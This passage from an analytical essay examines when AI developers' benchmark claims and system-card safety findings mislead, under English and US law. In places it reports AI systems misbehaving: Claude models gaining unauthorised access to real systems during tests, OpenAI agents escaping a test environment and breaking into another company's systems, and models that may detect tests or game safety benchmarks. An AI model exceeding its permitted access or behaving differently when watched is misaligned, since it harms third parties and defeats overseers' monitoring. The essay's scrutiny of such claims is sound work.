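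The approach is less useful for test results, because licences and use policies don't normally mention them. A developer that wants to hide a bad score can easily leave it out of all three documents. It would be more useful for officials to compare the system card with the developer's report to the AI Office, because that report must include every relevant result and would show them what the system card omits. But officials must also protect the developer's trade secrets, so they might be able to press it for a correction but not tell its customers what was missing.

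## What a benchmark score implies beyond the number

Whether a system card breaks the untrue-statement rule depends on what its readers assume, which an official checking the card against a list doesn't need to know. "Our model scored 75.4 on DeepSWE" states one fact, but customers will infer more from it. Anything they would reasonably infer is an implied representation, which can be false even if the number is right. Australian judges found an implied representation in a bare grade when they held that a credit agency's AAA rating of an investment implied that the agency had reasonable grounds for it.

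A benchmark score might imply four claims. A reasonable reader would probably infer a modest version of each, but the stronger versions are doubtful.

| Implied claim | What a reasonable reader would infer | What is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| The score is typical of the model | The model would get about the same score if it took a similar test again | The model will do equally well on the reader's own work |
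| The score belongs to the version on sale | It does, if the developer gives it on a product page or in a launch announcement | It does, if the developer gives it in a research paper about a prototype |
| The compared models ran under like settings | Each model had the same number of tries and the same marking | The developer set up its rivals' models as carefully as its own |
| The developer didn't pick the tasks for the result | The score covers the whole benchmark, apart from any tasks dropped for reasons unrelated to the model's answers | The developer chose the benchmark without regard to how well its model did |

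These are only judgements about readers. The first claim matters most because a buyer has little use for a score the model wouldn't get again. The last doubtful claim is the weakest because people expect companies to advertise the tests they do well on, so leaving out whole benchmarks is a separate problem.

### The best of ten

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, each of which would solve 70% of a certain kind of task in the long run. All ten take a 500-task test, and by chance each scores a little above or below 70%. The standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the mean, which here is about 70 + 1.54 × 2.05 = 73.2%.

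The developer releases that version and announces, "Our model scored 73.2%." This is accurate, but it fails the five-step test for drafts. Readers will conclude that the model solves about 73% of such tasks. The developer knows that it tested ten versions, which averaged 70%, and picked the one with the highest score. A reader who also knew this would expect the model to score about 70% next time. The difference wouldn't matter if the best rival scored 60%, but if the rival scored 72%, the announcement would put the wrong model first.

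The developer could correct the claim by testing the chosen version again on new tasks and publishing that score. It could also narrow the claim to "the best of ten versions scored 73.2%, and the average was 70%". Adding the usual margin of error, about four points either way, would not be enough, because readers would assume the true figure was as likely to be above 73.2% as below it, when it is almost certainly below.

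If the developer's staff honestly believe the 73.2% figure, they have not committed deceit. But under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the developer would need to show that it had reasonable grounds for the belief. That might be hard if it employs many statisticians, who could be expected to notice that the figure is misleading.

The calculation assumes that each version's luck is independent, which is unrealistic because all ten versions take the same 500 tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, so the shared luck adds nothing to the gain from picking the highest score. Versions of one model also tend to fail on the same tasks. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 cuts it from 3.2 points to 2.2, a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to 1.0, and identical answers would cut it to zero. For ten equally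 good versions, 3.2 points is therefore best read as an upper estimate.

In practice the versions won't be equally good, and finding the best one is a legitimate reason to test them. Suppose their true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of two points, and the luck in their scores is again independent. The top score will then be about 74.4%, but that version's true accuracy will be about 72.1%. The developer has found a better model but has overstated its accuracy by more than two points.

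### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Some developers have been able to do something like this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million contests and found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025 they traced 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

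To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the company where many of them worked. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but their figures are inconsistent. They report about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, although the gain should grow with the number of versions.

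LMArena, the company behind the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test privately, under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that the simulation used an arbitrary figure for how much scores vary. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap between them was only noise. That is right, since a gap of 17 points would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. But this does not answer the criticism, because a developer that picks its highest score benefits from this noise.

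LMArena's better argument is that users keep voting after a model's release, so a lucky score soon moves back towards the model's true score. *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical note, also distinguishes choosing a version that scored well by chance from finding one that people prefer, which LMArena considers part of a benchmark's job. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. This is a good way to disclose selection, because the reader sees the warning beside the score. A developer that uses a fixed test of 500 tasks cannot make the same argument, because no new votes will correct the 73.2% on its launch page.

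Private testing may also make a score less typical because each version a company enters collects more of the users' questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in training from none to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result proves nothing about the Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge. The experiment does show that a model can get much better at one style of question without getting much better in general, but most people who see a high rank will assume the model is better in general.

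In its first reply, the Arena stressed that it published scores only for models that companies released. This disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, who thought it skipped the real problem, that companies could discard their worse scores. The reassurance about released models was also doubtful. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place, and users wondered why it seemed worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this may be because Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". Meta had disclosed the difference in a chart on its own website, but anyone who saw only "Llama 4 Maverick, second place" would surely have assumed that the rank belonged to the Maverick they could use. More votes would not have corrected that impression, because they would have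 been for the version Meta entered.

### Unequal tries and unequal effort

When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it published a chart comparing its models with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for school students. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* explains that the comparison was flawed because some of xAI's figures used "cons@64", a method in which the model answers each question 64 times and only its most common answer counts. o3-mini-high had scored 86.6 with one try per question. With one try, Grok 3 scored 77.3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini scored 82, both lower than OpenAI's model.

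Repeated tries help a lot when a model is often right but unreliable. Suppose it solves a question on 60% of its tries, and its wrong answers are spread over many different numbers. With one try, it earns 0.6 of a mark on average. If it gets 64 tries and only its most common answer is scored, that answer will almost certainly be right and earn the full mark.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company was only copying OpenAI's own practice. If so, OpenAI's staff were in a poor position to complain, but that doesn't change what readers of the chart believed. xAI's stronger defence is that it gave the single-try scores in the same announcement, so a careful reader could redo the comparison. A chart that ranks models still implies that the ranking would hold if every model were scored the same way, and xAI's ranking did not. Ranking models this way is one of the easiest practices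 in this section to call a half-truth.

A short disclosure can avoid the problem. Google states in one sentence of its evaluation notes for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite that the single-attempt scores don't use majority voting. It also generally ran rival models at their highest reasoning settings.

Differences in reasoning effort are harder to judge than differences in the number of tries. On 12 August 2026, xAI published a table comparing Grok 4.6 at "high" with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at "max". Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026) points out that these comparisons do not use equal computing power. Each company names its own settings, so one company's "high" may use more computation than another's "max". A reader could not reasonably infer from the labels that the models had equal computing budgets, only that xAI hadn't held its rivals back. xAI's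 footnote supports that inference, because it explains that the company used the best self-reported or publicly available score for each rival.

Meta followed a similar policy for Muse Spark 1.3. The developer site Tenten reports that Meta chose the highest comparable score for each competitor and cautioned that its settings for their models were only a best effort. The comparison with Meta's own previous model is more troublesome. Meta lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 75.4 on DeepSWE and Muse Spark 1.2 at 55.0, but it ran the new model at the max setting and the old one at xhigh. Although the column headings disclose this, many readers will credit the whole 20.4-point gain to a better model, when some of it may come from letting the model think for longer. With a score for Muse Spark 1.3 at xhigh, readers could have separated the two effects.

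The size of a lead can also imply too much. Muse Spark 1.3 beat Opus 5 on DeepSWE by 1.4 points. According to Tenten, the benchmark has 113 tasks, so the lead is about a task and a half. Readers wouldn't normally infer from a table that the order is certain, but a claim that one model is "better than" another at programming needs more support than a lead this small.

### A score on 477 tasks out of 500

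OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which became a well-known example of a score on an incomplete test. The benchmark has 500 problems from real software projects, and OpenAI left out 23 of them. On the full set, GPT-5 would have scored between about 71.5% (74.9 × 477/500) if it had failed all 23 and about 76.1% if it had solved them all.

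OpenAI disclosed this. The page's second paragraph gives the 74.9% without qualification, but the caption under the chart mentions the 23 missing problems, and a footnote lists them all by name. OpenAI explained that the solutions to these problems did not reliably pass on its infrastructure. That reason has nothing to do with GPT-5's answers, so 71.5% is a worst case rather than the model's real score.

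The practice was also fairly common. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch leaves out 16 tasks for the same reason, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. For later releases, Anthropic fixed the problems and used all 500. Meta also repaired the tests for three tasks when it evaluated the first Muse Spark, and one of them is on OpenAI's list. OpenAI could therefore probably have fixed some of its 23.

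Whether the omission was material depends on how close rival scores were. If a rival had scored 73% on all 500 tasks, GPT-5 would fall behind it only by solving fewer than eight of the missing 23, which is unlikely for a model that solved three-quarters of the rest. To stay ahead of a rival at 74.5%, GPT-5 would need to solve 16 of the 23. At its average rate it would solve about 17, so that lead would be doubtful. A developer that claims first place by a fraction of a point should put the number of tasks next to the claim.

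Another score on the same page is open to more serious criticism. Near the top, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had scored 96.7% on the telecom part of τ²-bench, a test of handling customer-service requests with software tools. The older o3 scored 58.2%. OpenAI's detailed table at the bottom shows much less progress on the benchmark's other two parts. GPT-5 scored 81.1% on retail against o3's 80.2%, and 62.6% on airlines against o3's 64.8%. OpenAI always named the telecom part, and it had a reason to stress it, since that part was two months old and no model in the original publication had scored above 49%. But a company choosing a model for an airline's help desk could easily conclude from the first screen that GPT-5 was much better than o3 at that work.

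An accurate score can also lose its meaning as people learn more about the test. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, chosen from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, far more than the 23 tasks OpenAI had dropped earlier. Yet Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard had Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September 2026. Either someone had repaired many of the tests, or some of the models had learned what those tests would accept. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

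### "Level 4" and "fully driverless"

A reader who knows that SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks will assume that a score on it covers all 500, because the name refers to a defined set. An American case about self-driving taxis shows how much a definition can matter. The investors in *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (2025) sued General Motors (GM), its subsidiary Cruise and several executives over their descriptions of Cruise's cars. Judge Shalina Kumar, of a federal court in Michigan, was deciding which claims could continue, and at that stage she took the investors' factual allegations as true. Her ruling therefore does not establish that any of the statements was false.

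The investors complained that the cars were not "fully driverless" because remote staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kumar dismissed that part of the claim. The phrase was true in context, since GM's executives had consistently explained that they meant there was no safety driver in the car, and both Cruise and the press had disclosed the remote staff.

"Level 4" was different because it comes from a technical scale published by the Society of Automotive Engineers. A Level 4 system must do all the driving within the conditions it is designed for and bring the car to a safe stop when something goes wrong. The investors alleged that remote staff had taken over the driving 2–4% of the time and that cars had often stalled in traffic. Kumar held that this was enough to allege that the "Level 4" statements were false. A car that drives itself 96% of the time does not meet the Level 4 definition,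 though it might satisfy most people's idea of self-driving.

One executive had also described Cruise's system as working with "the human out of the loop". Kumar thought a reasonable investor could take this to mean that no human helped at all, because it referred directly to human involvement. She dismissed the complaint about "safer than a human driver", however, because the investors had described the cars' bad driving without giving comparable facts about human drivers. Someone who wanted to challenge "better than GPT-5.6 Sol at coding" would likewise have to show more than that the model wrote bad code, because GPT-5.6 Sol's code might be worse.

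The investors also had to show fault, and Kumar found nothing to suggest that GM's executives knew, or recklessly ignored, that the cars fell short of Level 4. According to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026), she released GM and those executives from the suit in February 2026 because they had not made the statements the investors could still challenge.

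The ruling does not bind English judges, but they would probably treat technical terms similarly. "Pass@1" is a technical term like "Level 4". A developer that gave its model five tries at each task and reported the best result as pass@1 would have made an ordinary false statement, regardless of the impression it gave. "Coding performance" is more like "fully driverless", since its meaning depends on what the developer has said around it. Benchmark names are also technical terms, but only with a version number. For Grok 4.6, xAI reported 26% on version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, a test of working from a computer's command line, while Artificial Analysis reported 88.4% on version 2.1. "Grok scored 88.4% on Terminal-Bench" would be accurate but nearly useless without the version number.

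This approach makes exact terms riskier for a developer than vague praise, because exact terms have definitions against which its claims can be checked. That gives buyers a reason to distrust vague praise, but it is a poor reason to be more lenient with developers who misuse exact terms.

### The Firefox exploits

Kumar used Cruise's other documents to interpret "fully driverless". A developer might hope that a full system card would similarly keep a short summary from being judged misleading.

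In 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model it initially withheld from the public, could turn bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos fully succeeded in 72% of its attempts, compared with about 1% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. One summary presented the two percentages as measures of how often each model could turn a Firefox bug into something harmful.

A critic objected that the summary had dropped most of what a reader needed to know. Anthropic had used a testing program that imitated Firefox 147 without some of the browser's most important defences. Nearly all of Mythos's successes also relied on the same two bugs, which had already been fixed in Firefox. When Anthropic removed those bugs, full successes fell to 4.4%. The critic took these facts from Anthropic's own account, so Anthropic had disclosed the weaker defences, but the summary left them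 out.

The summary was right that Mythos was much better than Opus 4.6 at this task, since both models faced the same weakened target. But the 72% does not support the natural inference that Mythos could break into the browser on an ordinary person's computer nearly three times out of four. The 4.4% isn't the true rate either, because it also comes from a browser without its full defences and leaves out the two easiest bugs, which a real attacker would use.

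Anthropic did not write that summary and would not normally be liable for it. The case is harder when a developer publishes both a full card and its own misleading summary. A sensible standard is the prospectus rule, which judges a summary by whether it misleads when read with the rest of the document. On that standard, "72% in a test with some browser defences removed" would be fair, but "Mythos can exploit Firefox 72% of the time" would not, because readers would take it to mean something the card contradicts. A link to the card would help only those who followed it, and the gold-mine promoters in *Aaron's Reefs* had also told investors where to find the contracts.

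Sometimes the head of a company writes the misleading summary. xAI was unusually candid in its table for Grok 4.6, which covered ten benchmarks and marked in bold the seven on which a competitor did better. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, then wrote on X that the model was "objectively #1 when considering intelligence, speed & cost". As Onyx Digital Intelligence observes, a combined ranking depends on how much weight each factor gets, so it is not objective. A court would probably treat the remark as opinion or sales talk. Less than a day after the launch, a post with 477,000 views said that Grok had crushed GPT-5.6 Sol, based only on GDPVal-AA, a benchmark on which Grok led by 1753 to 1728. If those scores work like chess ratings, Grok would win about 54% of direct comparisons.

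Nobody in that chain invented a number, and the full table was on xAI's launch page throughout. Developers can't stop others from omitting the qualifications when they repeat a result. They can make it harder by putting the most important one in the label, such as "72%, browser defences off", because people who copy a chart usually copy its labels too.

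## What a safety finding in a system card implies

Outsiders can at least try to reproduce a benchmark score, but much of the safety information in a system card is judgement, such as "the risk is low" or "we found no evidence of deception". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control, and that a good result on a safety benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it.

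English courts have long dealt with vague judgements by asking what facts the speaker implied, so the rule on untrue statements may still be useful when nobody can show that a safety finding itself is wrong.

### When an opinion implies facts

In *Smith v Land and House Property Corporation* (1884), the sellers of a hotel described the man who rented it as "a most desirable tenant". He had paid one quarter's rent bit by bit and under pressure, and hadn't paid the next at all. The sellers argued that "desirable" was only their opinion. Lord Justice Bowen said that when the side that knows the facts best gives an opinion, very often "he impliedly states that he knows facts which justify his opinion". The sellers knew of no such facts, so the buyer could refuse to complete the purchase.

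In *Bankers Trust v Dharmala* (1996), Mr Justice Mance applied the same idea to a bank. Dharmala, an Indonesian company, lost heavily on two complicated interest-rate contracts when American rates rose in 1994. The bank claimed about $65 million, and Dharmala argued that the bank had misrepresented the contracts. The judge accepted that someone who recommends or describes a product to a less knowledgeable listener may imply that they know facts justifying what they say, or at least have reasonable grounds for it. Whether they do depends partly on the listener. Dharmala, which had presented itself as able to assess such contracts, lost the case.

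An AI developer is in much the same position as the hotel's owners. It ran the tests, has the transcripts, and knows which safeguards were switched off at the time. If it writes that the risk is low, readers can fairly infer that it knows facts which justify this, but not that it is right. So if its model later does something terrible, the developer has not necessarily misrepresented anything.

The US Supreme Court reached a similar but more cautious position in *Omnicare v Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later alleged that some of them involved illegal kickbacks, and investors sued. Justice Kagan held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached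 the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A company has probably misled people if it says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having asked a lawyer, or while knowing that the government disagrees.

Kagan also set a limit. Investors know that opinions involve weighing conflicting facts, so a company need not mention that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved. An investor has to identify particular missing facts about the basis for the opinion, which Kagan admitted was "no small task". This seems a sensible limit for system cards too, because staff at an AI company will disagree about almost any risk, and a card that recorded every doubt would be unreadable.

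The table applies these cases to some typical findings. No court has ruled on any of these findings, so the middle column is a judgement about how readers would understand them.

| Finding | What a reader would probably infer | What would make that false |
|---|---|---|
| "The risk is low" | The developer considered the main ways the model could cause harm and knows of nothing that clearly contradicts its conclusion | It knew that a safeguard on which the conclusion depends had repeatedly failed |
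| "We don't believe the model can do this" | Somebody tested it properly, or had another good reason | Nobody tested it, or an unpublished test showed that it can |
| "We found no evidence of this" | The developer looked in a way that would probably have found it | The search could hardly have succeeded |

### Searches that find nothing

The last finding in the table sounds the most factual but is the easiest to abuse, because "we found no evidence" can be true even if no one looked in the relevant place. For example, a man who has looked for his keys only in the kitchen can truthfully say he has found no evidence that they are in the car.

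How much readers can learn from a null result depends on the size and quality of the search. If a model deceives users in 1% of conversations, a developer that checks 100 conversations has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no deception. A developer that checks *n* conversations and finds none can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 conversations. If the checking software detects only half of the deceptions, the limit doubles to 6%. On a service with a million conversations a day, "we found no evidence of deception" would then be consistent with nearly 60,000 deceptions a day.

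Even this assumes the model behaves the same in tests as with customers. If it can detect tests and behaves better in them, checking more test conversations won't show how it behaves with customers.

Most readers of "no evidence" will assume a better search than the developer ran, so under the five-step test for drafts the developer should describe the search or drop the claim. One sentence would be enough to avoid misleading them, such as "We found no cases in 100 conversations, using a checker that catches about half of them."

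On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan, which relied on an AI agent to search, missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

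A statement in July that there were only three incidents would have been honest but wrong. The later null result deserves more confidence because the search was much larger and found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that the method works. Readers can also see the method's weaknesses, since the first stage would have missed a transcript with no recognisable sign of internet access.

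METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, was similarly open about a weak test in its June 2026 summary of work on Claude Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but reported that it could not do so and would need more hard tasks (METR, 2026). It still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and made clear that this judgment rested partly on past trends and on a little information from Anthropic.

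### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company's opinion about what its model can't do may also decide which safeguards the company has to use. This was at issue in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its published system for classifying risks and deciding what to do about them. A "high" rating means the model might help someone cause significant harm through hacking.

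The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own rules. It said the framework required special safeguards to stop a model with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the Midas Project had misread the framework. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

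Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to be right that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it had no definitive test for this. A spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate" the ability in proxy evaluations, which measure something related, and that internal experts had confirmed the conclusion. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

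How much a null result lowers the estimated risk depends on how good the proxy tests are. In an invented example, experts start out thinking there is a 30% chance that a model has long-range autonomy. If the proxy tests would miss that ability 40% of the time, a null result lowers the chance to 0.12/0.82, or about 15%. If the tests would miss it 80% of the time, the chance only falls to about 26%. In either case, the developer can truthfully say that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability.

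OpenAI can answer the charge of a half-truth fairly well, because it disclosed both its interpretation and its reliance on proxies. A reader of those disclosures would know that the finding was uncertain. The charge would be harder to answer in the case of someone who heard only that the model had "completed our full testing and governance process". If that person knew the framework and read it as Calvin did, they would assume that OpenAI had added the safeguards.

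English law would probably not help such a person much. A framework is mostly a set of promises, and under *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885) a statement of intention is false only if the speaker doesn't have that intention, so a company that breaks a promise it meant to keep did not misrepresent anything by making it. As for the claim of compliance, the Privy Council held in *Akerhielm v De Mare* (1959) that defendants are not liable in deceit if they honestly believed their statement as they understood it, even if they understood it wrongly. If OpenAI's staff sincerely read the framework as they say they did, they were not fraudulent.

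### The words of SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 is better suited to this kind of dispute because it prohibits a large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, from breaching its own framework, whatever it has told the public. The law also provides that any frontier developer "shall not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models "or its management of catastrophic risk". A large frontier developer also must not make such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework".

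Neither rule applies to a statement "that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The penalty for a large developer can reach $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project could complain about OpenAI but could not sue it under this law.

The word "misleading" means that a developer can't defend itself by pointing out that its statement was literally true, as Patrick Thompson did with his $110,000 loan. The exception also deals sensibly with opinions. A developer that honestly believes its model is safe, but has no reasonable basis for the belief, would not be liable in deceit in England. The California exception would not protect it, however, because good faith isn't enough by itself. A court deciding whether "the risk is low" was "reasonable under the circumstances"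 would ask much the same question as an English judge following *Dharmala*.

On the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation, the good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statements about compliance if its reading of its framework was reasonable. The exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse a breach of the framework itself. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. OpenAI's critics can therefore fairly ask why it put such an important clarification in a system card instead of a revised framework.

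The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI nine months later, but the opening paragraphs of its complaint don't mention GPT-5.3-Codex.

SB 53 is narrower than its wording suggests, because it defines a "catastrophic" risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It doesn't cover the claim that Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4 on DeepSWE, and it wouldn't cover a misleading claim that a model gives good medical advice unless the danger was on that scale.

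New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from *knowingly* making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the documents the law required. That was narrower than SB 53 because the state would have had to prove knowledge, as the Crown did against Lord Kylsant, though it was wider in that it mentioned omissions. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the Act much closer to California's law.

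The main remaining differences are in enforcement. Both states cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, but New York allows up to $3 million for later ones. New York also requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. A short deadline may make early statements less reliable, as the fourth Claude incident suggests, so developers would be wise to label them as provisional.

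### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's safety findings have had closer outside scrutiny than most. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers whether its models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February, although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The argument depends on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (the ability to do harm unnoticed) and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment. The report also lists limitations, including that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

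Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed an internal version of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

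The difference in reasons matters because it affects how long a finding will hold. Two engineers may agree that a bridge is safe today, one because it is strong and the other because only bicycles use it, but they will disagree once lorries start to cross it. Similarly, a risk that is low because of limited abilities may not stay low beyond the next model or two, while one that is low because of good monitoring might. A customer or regulator who relied on Anthropic's argument to plan for 2027 could make a serious mistake even though its conclusion about July 2026 was correct.

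The public version may have been a half-truth, or Anthropic may have just made a permitted redaction. SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires where this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow. This is a reasonable standard for the report, whether or not it counts as one of those documents, and examples of how monitoring failed might well help an attacker.

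But being allowed to withhold a fact doesn't make it acceptable to leave a false impression with the facts that remain. Lord Cairns's test applies to the report. Three careful readers who saw the missing examples came away with a worse picture of the monitoring than the published evidence gave. On METR's account, what the public version said about monitoring was probably a half-truth, at least in the broad sense. The overall rating of "low" was not a half-truth, since METR saw the examples and still agreed with it. Outsiders can't be sure about either point, because they haven't seen the examples.

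Anthropic could have corrected the impression without revealing the examples by writing that some monitoring failures were too sensitive to describe and that readers should consider the monitoring less effective than the published evidence implied.

In Anthropic's defence, it gave METR the internal version. It had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they made only minor changes in response to its comments and kept all their conclusions. That makes it hard to believe Anthropic set out to deceive anyone. Anyone who reads both the report and the review now knows that the monitoring may be weaker than it looks, but the review doesn't help people who read only the report, or who read it in the two months before the review came out.

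Candour elsewhere in a document can also make an omission more misleading. The August report discloses several embarrassing episodes, including one in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, viewed the report favourably because he presumed that Anthropic had not left out anything worse without saying so. Readers naturally presume this of a frank document, so a developer with a reputation for honesty has to be especially careful about what it cuts.

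### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The same report has a clearer example. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

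The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was sincere, but it left out how unsure Anthropic was. If the best estimate were 1.9 with a typical error of 0.3 (both figures are invented), the chance that the true factor was above 2 would be about 37%, or somewhat less if the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Few people would say "not yet" at those odds without adding "probably".

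The doubt also mattered to the risk assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

*Omnicare* gives Anthropic some protection, since a company doesn't have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion. But Anthropic left out its own view that the opposite might well be true, and few facts are closer to the basis of an opinion. This is probably the better example of a half-truth, and the easier one to fix, since Anthropic could have added "probably" without revealing anything secret.

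Anthropic's general reason for redactions is more persuasive when it concerns technical evidence. For a related assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Since many people worry that AI is advancing too fast, this is a safety argument as well as a commercial one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about the redactions and includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Most of what is missing is therefore a pure omission that readers know about.

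Once a competent outside reviewer has told a developer that its grounds for an opinion are inadequate, the developer can't safely repeat that opinion without better grounds. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. If a customer who signed up after such a review sued under the Misrepresentation Act, an unanswered criticism would weaken the developer's defence.

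### California v OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit followed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. No court has ruled on Bonta's allegations.

California Attorney General Bonta's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the suit and accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes several assurances that he considers misleading. The table sorts them by what he would have to show if a court applied the English approach to facts and opinions.

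| Assurance, as Bonta describes it | Fact or opinion | What would make it untrue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested models in environments secure enough to stop them breaking out | Both, since "secure enough" is a judgement about a fact | OpenAI knew of weaknesses that made escape likely, or had no good reason to think the environments would hold |
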